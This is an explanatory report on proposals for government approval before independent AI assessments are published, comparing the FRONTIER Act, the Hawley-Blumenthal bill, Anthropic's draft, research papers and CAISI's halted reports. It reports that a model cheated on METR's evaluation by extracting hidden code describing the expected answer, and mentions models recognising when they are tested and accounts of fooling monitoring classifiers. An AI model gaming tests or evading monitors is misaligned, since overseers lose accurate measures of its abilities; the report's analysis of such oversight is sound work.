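# Government approval before independent AI assessments are published: the proposals and the arguments on both sides

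## What is an independent AI assessment, and what would approval before publication mean?

An independent AI assessment is a test, evaluation or audit of an AI system by someone other than the company that developed it. Universities, non-profit groups, commercial auditors and government institutes carry out such assessments, and many publish what they find. Approval before publication would mean that these assessors could not publish their findings until a government body permitted it.

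The question matters more now because outside testing is about to increase greatly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by Miranda Bogen and colleagues, lists state laws, federal bills, executive action and calls from industry that all aim to formalize it. More testing will produce more findings, and people already disagree about who gets to see them. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they fear for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). An approval law would give a government official the control over publication that developers sometimes hold by contract.

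### What an assessment contains

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as a broad term for two activities, verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic version of either or both, in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims against a standard. Some assessments involve little testing. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026), a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, published a review of Anthropic's written argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research.

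Most of the dispute concerns tests of models, which usually have five parts: a question, a test set, a way of running the model, a score and an interpretation. METR's (2026) June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has all five. METR asked how well the model handles long software tasks and whether it could fully automate AI research. The test set was METR's own suite of software tasks. METR ran the model inside an agent harness, a program that lets a model act, see the result and act again. The score was a "50% time horizon", the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) at which the model succeeds half the time.

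Interpreting the results was the hard part because the model cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR regarded none of the three estimates as robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. If the passage about cheating were removed from the report, any one of the three estimates would mislead readers.

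Even when nobody cheats, a score is hard to interpret on its own. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval around that score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. The institute therefore wants assessors to publish their purpose, method, model version, settings, prompts, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, and to be open by default.

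It also wants them to hold some things back. A test of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks may need detailed questions with correct answers, and someone could use those answers as instructions. A test of a model's safeguards produces a record of the prompts that defeated them. For the public version, the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that assessors describe how they built and checked the test set, perhaps with invented sample items, and send the real material only to the developer or to vetted bodies. The template in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is similar. The assessor states the number of items, the grading method and how human experts scored, and adds a sample transcript, redacted where necessary. Assessors also have a reason to keep harmless test items private. Published items can end up in the training data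 of later models, and the test then no longer reliably measures what those models can do.

Scores and conclusions are safer to publish, though not always harmless. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, cited a joint finding by American and British government testers that the guardrails of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, do not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The finding contains no technique, but an attacker could still use it to choose a model, and a bank could use it to decide what to prepare for.

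Commercial secrets appear in other parts of the assessment. METR (2026) describes confidentiality rules that put information about unreleased models in the most restricted class, including what a model can do, when it is tested and which company built it. Staff refer to such a model only by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR shares its own tasks and methods more freely and eventually publishes much of this work. So the dangerous material often belongs to the assessor, while the commercially secret material belongs to the developer. A law about "sensitive findings" would cover both, although the reasons for secrecy differ, as do the people who could complain of a leak.

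### Who carries out assessments

University researchers have no product to sell, and they have strong reasons to publish. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, gave the usual argument for using outside evaluators, which is that companies normally "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

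METR is the non-profit that comes up most often. It accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models.

Commercial auditors are the newer part of the field. Brundage and colleagues want both for-profit and non-profit auditors, and they worry about auditors that depend on the companies they audit for income. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims now rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors the developers choose. That fairly describes most work that needs inside access, but METR has tested several Chinese models without their makers' involvement.

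Government institutes test models too. Britain, Canada, France and Singapore all have one, and the British institute, UK AISI, shares evaluation guidance with the others through an international network. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones.

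### Three ways to get at a model

What an approval law would change depends less on the type of assessor than on how the assessor got access.

Some assessors use a public model and their own resources. METR did this with DeepSeek and Qwen, and labels those reports "No company involvement". Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public products and information. Because the developer has told these assessors nothing in confidence, no one has to approve what they publish, and an approval law would introduce that requirement.

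Other assessors get special access under a contract with the developer. The terms usually vary by contract and are rarely public. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) and a version labelled "railfree". In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

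The remaining assessors work for the government or hold classified information, which the state has legally marked secret for national security. In May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments (NIST, 2026). Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from across government may take part. The government can hold back a report here without an approval law, because it employs the assessors and decides what is secret.

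A single report can mix these kinds of access. METR was free to publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 work that relied only on information that had become public, but it needed OpenAI's consent to publish the rest. A law that classified assessors by type would not account for such mixed reports, and one that classified information by its origin would require reviewing reports almost line by line.

### Degrees of control

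The mildest requirement a government could impose is notice, where the assessor tells an agency what it has found but doesn't need permission to publish. For example, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have a licensed assessor send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

An embargo delays publication for a fixed period, after which the author may publish even if the agency objects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four large developers, involved a private version of this. METR sent the developers a draft one week before the planned publication date, stating that this was notice and not a request for approval. A law requiring assessors to give an agency the same week's notice would create a short embargo.

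Compulsory redaction goes further, because someone other than the author decides what must be removed. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that, after OpenAI's review, one report lacked some wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, but that none of this affected the conclusions. In a government version, an official would decide what to cut. Officials can also press for more disclosure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer makes the redactions, and the Commerce Department reviews any that it or an attorney general considers too broad.

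Under a rule of approval before publication, an assessment cannot be published until someone approves it. The contract behind the GPT-5.6 report gave OpenAI this power over everything that drew on its confidential information. The full requirement would give the power to a government agency instead and extend it to tests of public models.

An outright ban differs from an approval requirement because the assessor cannot apply for permission to publish. Khanna cited public reports that CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports" and asked the Commerce Department to justify the decision. If the public reports are accurate, the ban applied to the government's own assessor, which is much easier to restrict than a university.

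Approval differs from the milder forms in what happens when the agency does nothing. Under notice or an embargo, the assessor still publishes. Under compulsory redaction, the assessor also publishes, in full, if the law requires the agency to mark the passages it wants removed. Under approval, the report stays unpublished, so an overworked agency can suppress it without deciding to. The labels can therefore be misleading. An embargo that an agency may renew without limit is approval in practice. An approval rule that treats silence as consent after 30 days is closer to an embargo during which the agency can veto publication. Lawyers call both bans and permit requirements prior restraint, which means official control of speech before publication rather than punishment afterwards.

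### Release approval and licences for assessors

Two other kinds of government permission come up in the same debates, and it is easy to take either for approval before publication.

Release approval is a rule that a developer may not release a model until a government body permits it. One bill comes close to this. Biometric Update describes it as banning deployment of covered models unless the developer complies with an Energy Department testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Proposals differ on how much power the government should have. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written by an advocate of outside verification, reports that Anthropic would let the government block a model that an outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give it a more advisory role. Either way, the government's decision is about the model, and whether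 the assessor may publish is a separate question. For example, on 26 June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and METR published its assessment of the model the same day.

Licensing determines who may do official assessments. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire an "independent verification organization", and anyone acting as one needs a licence from the Commerce Department. A bill in the New York State Legislature would have a state office accredit verifiers and set the grounds for revoking accreditation. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* orders a study of whether such licences are feasible.

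A licence gives the government some influence over what an assessor writes, because the agency that grants it can revoke it. The effect depends on the grounds for revocation. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer failed to act. This gives assessors a reason to report problems bluntly, whereas vaguer grounds could encourage them to soften their reports. The bill also defines "assessment" narrowly, as a licensed organisation's review of a very large developer's risk management, so a university team that tests a public chatbot on its own initiative doesn't need a licence.

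## Which bills and policy papers would require approval, and which stop short of it?

Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act in the House and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the Senate, would make independent assessments part of federal law. Neither explicitly requires assessors to get government approval before they publish, though the Senate bill would have much the same effect on assessments inside a classified government programme. Approval before publication appears in two research papers. One is about how governments could police an international halt to AI development, and the other is about whether US law would let the government classify AI research. Both papers are mainly about research that makes AI more capable, so their rules would cover some assessments but not others.

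### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The House proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire a licensed auditor. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states that CAISI would have issued the licences and received the audits, and that state attorneys general could have opted to receive copies. The summary describes public posting of the developer's safety framework and its report on each new model, but not of the audits. The auditor would therefore have had to notify the government, but the summary does not mention any need for the government's permission to publish.

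Two sections of the draft concerned speech directly. One protected employees and independent contractors of AI companies who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. The other ordered the Commerce Department to study how the government pressures AI companies over content moderation. The Cato Institute, which reviewed the draft's effects on free speech, acknowledged that it did not create major new challenges. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* highlights another clause, which restricted state law for three years.

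*Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, the two representatives and four co-sponsors introduced the draft's part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (now H.R. 9925). The bill moves the licensing power from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and has no equivalent of the draft's whistleblower protection. In September 2026 it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending in early January 2027.

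### Who publishes under the FRONTIER Act

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require two kinds of outside review. Every "large frontier developer" would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer is large if, over the past three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed assessor, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's protection against catastrophe is adequate.

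For both audits and licensed assessments, the developer must "conspicuously publish" a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. An audit report goes first to the developer alone, but a licensed assessment also goes straight to the Commerce Department, so officials may have the full text for up to a month before the public sees any of it.

During that month, the Under Secretary may, for example, order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. But nothing in the bill lets the Under Secretary pause the 30-day period, and a second assessment would not delay publication of the first.

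The bill lets the developer decide what to redact from the public version of the report, even for national security. The developer may omit material only as far as "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and it must describe and justify each redaction. When an official challenges a redaction as "overbroad", the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and may read the full report to do so.

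The bill has no matching procedure for a redaction that is too narrow. If an official reads a report in the first week and decides that one paragraph would help attackers, the official can ask the developer to remove it, and the developer can do so on grounds of public safety. If the developer refuses, the bill gives the official no power to order the removal, though existing secrecy law would still apply to classified material. The bill's formal power to intervene can therefore only be used to increase disclosure.

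Audits have weaker rules. The developer makes "appropriate redactions", and no one has a right to have them reviewed. The audit clauses are also inconsistent about what the Commerce Department gets. One gives it the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

A developer that fails to publish a licensed assessment also faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The lead assessor must certify that the report "does not omit any material information". Knowingly omitting such information breaches the Act, so an official who pressed an assessor to drop a material finding from the original report would be asking the assessor to break the law.

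### Findings that could stay out of public view

The publication rule for licensed assessments covers only the regular reports. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the assessor must send a supplemental report to the Commerce Department and the developer within seven days. State attorneys general can choose to receive it too. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the supplemental report, and it exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the department from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records.

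An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue a provisional order restricting the model for up to 45 days. Congress learns of the order within three days, but the Secretary has to publish only final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift them. The public could therefore learn of the most serious findings after Commerce and Congress do, even if no official has refused permission to publish them.

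The bill neither allows nor forbids the assessor to publish its findings itself. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and an assessor who broke them would face a dispute with the developer. The bill gives licensed assessors immunity from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe, but that immunity doesn't appear to cover a claim for breach of confidence. The assessor might also worry about losing its licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if the assessor fails to comply with its statutory obligations. The extent of that risk would depend on regulations not yet written.

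Those regulations are the most likely way an approval step could be added without a new vote in Congress. The Under Secretary may set "approaches, formats, and procedures" for publications and procedures for redactions. A regulation might require developers to file the redacted version a few days before posting it, which would give the department advance notice. Using this authority to block publication would be much harder, because the statute requires publication within 30 days. Congress could easily create a power to block publication by amending the statute to let the Under Secretary add redactions, or to make publication wait until the department had finished its review.

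A state might still try to regulate assessors the bill doesn't cover, such as university teams that test public chatbots. The bill's ban on new state obligations in the field of outside auditing applies only to obligations on AI developers, so a state law that required assessors to seek approval might still be valid.

### Classified assessments in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* comes closer to requiring approval, though it contains much less about publication. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, and it proposes the Energy Department testing programme mentioned earlier. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system on request.

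The programme would offer "standardized and classified testing and evaluation". To the extent feasible, it would also arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments and blind model evaluations to maintain transparency and reliability". The bill doesn't explain how classified assessments would maintain transparency.

The word "classified" could plausibly mean two things here. It may describe the setting, with security-cleared assessors working in secure rooms because the weights and the weapons-related test questions are sensitive. In that case, some of their conclusions could be published afterwards. Or it may mean that the whole report would be secret. Under either reading, the assessor would handle classified information and could not lawfully publish it until an official released it. In practice, the assessor would need approval before publishing that information, though under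 existing secrecy rules rather than a new permit.

The bill sets no deadline for releasing results and gives assessors no procedure for challenging officials who they think have withheld too much. The programme must give participating developers a formal report on the risks it found. Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with yearly updates, and the plan must "summarize and analyze outcomes from testing". The bill doesn't require a public version of either document, so the public would depend on what the Energy Department, Congress or the developer chose to release.

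The bill imposes daily fines for refusing to take part and for deploying without complying. It creates no separate penalty for assessors, so an assessor who leaked a classified finding would face the ordinary secrecy laws.

The bill would not stop METR from testing a public Chinese model with its own tasks and publishing the score, because that work takes place outside the classified programme. Nor does it forbid a developer to give an outside assessor private access. A problem would arise if the programme displaced such arrangements, for instance if developers saw no reason to pay for a public assessment after the government's secret one. The bill neither encourages nor prevents this.

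The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A February 2026 copy of the Senate text still listed it as proposed, and it too lapses when this Congress ends in January. If it passed, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Anthropic's draft, the Senate talks and Illinois

Anthropic's proposal gives the government less control over assessors than either bill. It started from a June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, under which a developer should engage at least one qualified outside evaluator "to publish a review of their evaluations and risk reports". The evaluator, rather than the developer, would publish the review, and no agency would have to approve it first.

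The company later turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes that report, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

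This is a narrow duty of notice. The listed risks are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model that evades its developer's controls. The government could block a model only if one of these threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Even then, Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

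The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, which removes the indirect pressure that a licensing agency could put on their wording. But it would strengthen the pressure to satisfy clients. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

The June framework is an imperfect guide to the draft's clauses. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law. His statement appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, along with a promise to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators. If that revision is kept, states could have more room to regulate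 evaluators than under the FRONTIER Act, and some might use it to regulate what evaluators publish. Mowshowitz objects to the draft because an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The text is still a company's discussion draft, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would revise it.

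In July 2026, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, which relays the newsletter Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks from its systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Both disputes were about developers and their models, and this second-hand account is too little evidence to show how the senators would treat assessors' reports.

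Illinois has gone further than any other state in requiring outside review. IAPP's *A view from DC* says mandatory third-party audits are the main difference between Illinois SB 315 and the similar laws in California and New York, and it describes the June House draft as expanding the same idea. As IAPP describes it, SB 315 requires developers to be audited, which is different from requiring auditors to seek permission. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the House draft came out, and by October Hashim was listing it with the California and New York laws that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override.

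There is less evidence from other countries. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules, including the voluntary commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and finds four common elements: a safety framework, public disclosure of it (often with redactions), risk assessment and risk mitigation. Most also require security measures, and many require developers to report incidents. Approval of outside findings isn't among the shared elements. But a list of common elements could easily miss an unusual rule in one country, so it doesn't show that no government has proposed requiring such approval.

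### Review before publication during a halt to AI development

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a submission requirement most clearly. It is a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours stopping the development of superintelligence. Scher assumes that countries have signed an agreement to halt that development until they can do it safely, and examines how they could check that no one was continuing forbidden research.

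Scher argues that controls on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same hardware. Researchers can also discover some of those algorithms with little hardware. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight high-end H100 chips provide. Inspectors could not reliably find every cluster of that size, so an agreement would also have to restrict research, and governments would need ways to monitor the people who do it.

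The paper lists 28 ways of doing so, including whistleblower rewards, search warrants and software that monitors employees' computers. Another is "pre-publication review of controlled research". Organisations and researchers in a high-risk category would submit their results to a verification authority, which would check that the work was not forbidden before it was published. Automated classifiers might speed up the review. Scher accepts that habits would have to change, since computer scientists sometimes work partly in public, for instance in open code repositories.

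Under a related mechanism, high-risk researchers would register their plans before starting, so that the authority could catch forbidden work in advance. This could be more intrusive for an assessor than review of the final report, because the authority would learn what the assessor meant to test, and perhaps how. Scher concedes that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to.

The proposal applies first to "high-risk" people and then to papers. People are high-risk if they are relatively likely to carry out forbidden research that matters, either because their legitimate work resembles it or because they have the skills and resources to do it. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic would qualify. Many evaluators might too, since some have worked at such companies and most know how to get strong performance out of a model. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate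 of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development, within a range from thousands to tens of millions.

Whether a particular assessment needed review would then depend on its contents. Scher deliberately leaves open what research to forbid, but the agreement behind the paper mostly targets work that advances the capabilities of leading models. A bare score doesn't advance them, and neither does a critique of a company's written safety argument, such as METR's review of Anthropic's. A report describing a new agent harness might, if the harness made existing models much better at long tasks. Some research would also be banned because it endangered the verification system. That system would use classifiers to monitor what people ask AI models to do, so the ban could plausibly cover detailed accounts of how to fool such classifiers, which assessments of safeguards often include.

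The test is also narrower than whether a finding is dangerous or embarrassing, so an authority that followed the paper would have no reason to hold back a report merely because it showed that a model was unsafe. Scher wants more assessments. Third-party evaluation of models is another of the 28 mechanisms, because an unexplained rise in a model's abilities would suggest that someone had broken the agreement. The paper treats the results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

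Scher describes pre-publication review in a single paragraph, with no time limit, appeal process or rule for what happens if the authority never replies. Under the agreement, each country "prohibits and prevents" forbidden research, and Scher thinks penalties could include prison. The paper includes no separate penalty for publishing permitted work without submitting it for review.

Scher's paper catalogues options for an agreement that doesn't exist, and informally ranks the mechanisms in each group by cost and benefit. Among the twelve for organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, automated code review ranks first and pre-publication review eighth. Scher also warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

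### Classification of AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines an approach that would need no international agreement. Congress would give certain agencies the power to classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside the government. Researchers would release their findings "when declassified by the government". Anyone who published earlier would face penalties similar to those for publishing other classified information.

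The model for classification by subject is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment someone produces it. Under Scher's review, authors submit their results and wait for a decision, whereas classification by subject automatically restricts every paper in the category, and authors have to work out whether theirs belongs there. Cautious authors would ask an agency first, while others might publish and be prosecuted for a mistake. Classification could therefore require permission without a formal application process, and it could discourage people whose work is close to the category but outside it.

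Mark and Scher pair release approval, which would govern the engineering of a model, with classification, which would govern the science behind it. They compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, and want to keep sensitive methods away from hostile actors. They call both policies sound but don't argue that governments should prioritize them over others.

Neither of these two policies clearly covers an assessment, because it isn't a model release and most assessments contain no algorithmic advance. If Congress let agencies classify only methods for building more capable systems, a team that tested a public model could still publish its score. But if the category were broader, such as "information about dangerous capabilities of frontier models", the score itself could be classified, even if the team had used only a paid account and its own questions. Test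 items for biological weapons and prompts that defeat safeguards are a harder case, because they are methods of a sort.

The choice of category would therefore matter more to assessors than the choice to classify at all. Mark and Scher discuss AI research in general terms and don't propose wording that would include or exclude evaluations. An exemption for assessments of public models would be simple to write, but it wouldn't settle whether reports that draw on both public and confidential access need approval.

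Mark and Scher write that an agency probably could not create such a scheme under existing law, so Congress would have to pass a new one. Administrative procedure might also be too slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI. The largest obstacle, in their view, is that courts would treat classification as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional.

### How close each text comes

The ranking depends on whether the proposals are compared by the strength of their controls or by how surely those controls would reach an independent assessment. The two research papers propose the strongest controls, since both would make authors wait for a government decision. Scher's review is the closest match because it explicitly includes submission before publication. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would most surely reach independent assessments because it names them and attaches the word "classified"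 to them, while the papers would cover them only incidentally.

The FRONTIER Act and the June draft are much further from requiring approval on both counts. Anthropic's draft, as reported, is further still, because the Commerce Department would neither license evaluators nor set standards for them. The table compares the four texts that have enough detail on publication, ordered by strength of control.

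| Text | Who may publish | Who sees it first | Who decides what to withhold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication review (Scher) | The researcher, after review | The verification authority | The authority, if the research is forbidden | Left to each country; possibly prison for forbidden research |
| Classification of research (Mark and Scher) | The researcher, after declassification | No fixed submission step | The agency with power to classify | Similar to other breaches of classification |
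| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (U.S. Senate) | No rule; classified material needs official release | The assessor and the Energy Department programme | Officials, under existing secrecy rules | At least $1 million a day for developers that don't take part; none specific to assessors |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessments (U.S. House of Representatives) | The developer must, within 30 days; no rule for the assessor | The Commerce Department and the developer together | The developer; the Under Secretary can review cuts that seem too broad | Up to $1 million a day for a developer that fails to publish |

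## How is publication already controlled without an approval law?

The US government already decides whether the public sees the results of its own AI tests. Contracts often give developers similar power over outside tests that need their cooperation. Even an assessor who tests a public model without help usually needs an account that the developer can close.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

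Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause would last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

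The officials could instruct a government office without any new legal power, and Cairncross may also have had a direct role in running it. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to co-manage CAISI, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By October, the White House was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to its own staff.

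The instruction applied only to CAISI's employees, but a university could not have run many of CAISI's tests, because developers often give CAISI unreleased models or versions without safeguards. For those models, a halt at CAISI may leave the public with no independent findings.

It is unclear whether developers also had a say in what CAISI published. NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement covers testing before and after release, and information-sharing, but not publication rights. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

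The executive order also set up a second, more secretive channel for testing. According to Senator Budd's office, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency must build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The director of the NSA decides when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believe the order gives a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If those officials are right, the public would learn less than before even if CAISI resumed publishing, because some of the testing would have moved to the classified process.

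Members of both parties have objected. In June, Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna, a Democrat, gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to justify the block on reports. In November, the White House still would not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, according to the AP story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

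### What CAISI has published since June

The center has continued to publish some research since the halt, although the same story describes it as having stopped. The publications list on NIST's website includes assessments of three Chinese models since the halt (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). It also includes guidance on responding to incidents and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. The center is taking comments on that draft until 22 February 2027. The list has no new assessment of a named American model.

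So the halt seems to be selective. It may also have changed less than the headlines suggested, because CAISI had apparently left most of its findings on American models unpublished before the pause was ordered. By early May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but NIST lists only a handful of published evaluations from that period, mainly of Chinese systems such as DeepSeek.

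American models still appear in the reports, for comparison with Chinese ones. CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, six weeks after the halt. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. In another test, of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures measure what the models could do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

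The text of the assessment doesn't name the American models. Readers learn that some of them are much better at attacking networks than Kimi K3, but not which ones, or which developer's safeguards therefore matter most. A week earlier, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did name American models, comparing the Chinese model's overall abilities to those of GPT-5.2 and its cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6. Both American models had been out for at least five months by then. The difference might reflect caution about the newest models, but two documents are too few to establish a policy.

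The GLM-5.2 report also shows that clearance can be quick. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, so any review by its superiors took at most nine days.

Some findings may have been left out of the published reports. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated party narratives. Khanna cites press reports that the latest evaluations leave this subject out, and the key findings that NIST published on GLM-5.2 contain nothing about it. Khanna's sources don't establish whether CAISI stopped running the tests or only stopped publishing the results. An outsider would find such an omission harder to notice than a blacked-out paragraph, because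 a report that never mentions censorship looks complete.

The White House has no authority over foreign institutes. In July, UK AISI published its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and announced that it would test Kimi K3 once the weights were released. Anyone can download these models, so UK AISI needed nobody's permission. It needs the developer's cooperation to test an American model before release, and the US government could ask the developer to refuse.

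### The unpublished testing framework

That possibility is one of the open questions about a set of unpublished federal rules. Executive Order 14409 called for a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. The administration has since produced a framework but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a de facto licensing system for models. Conner could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

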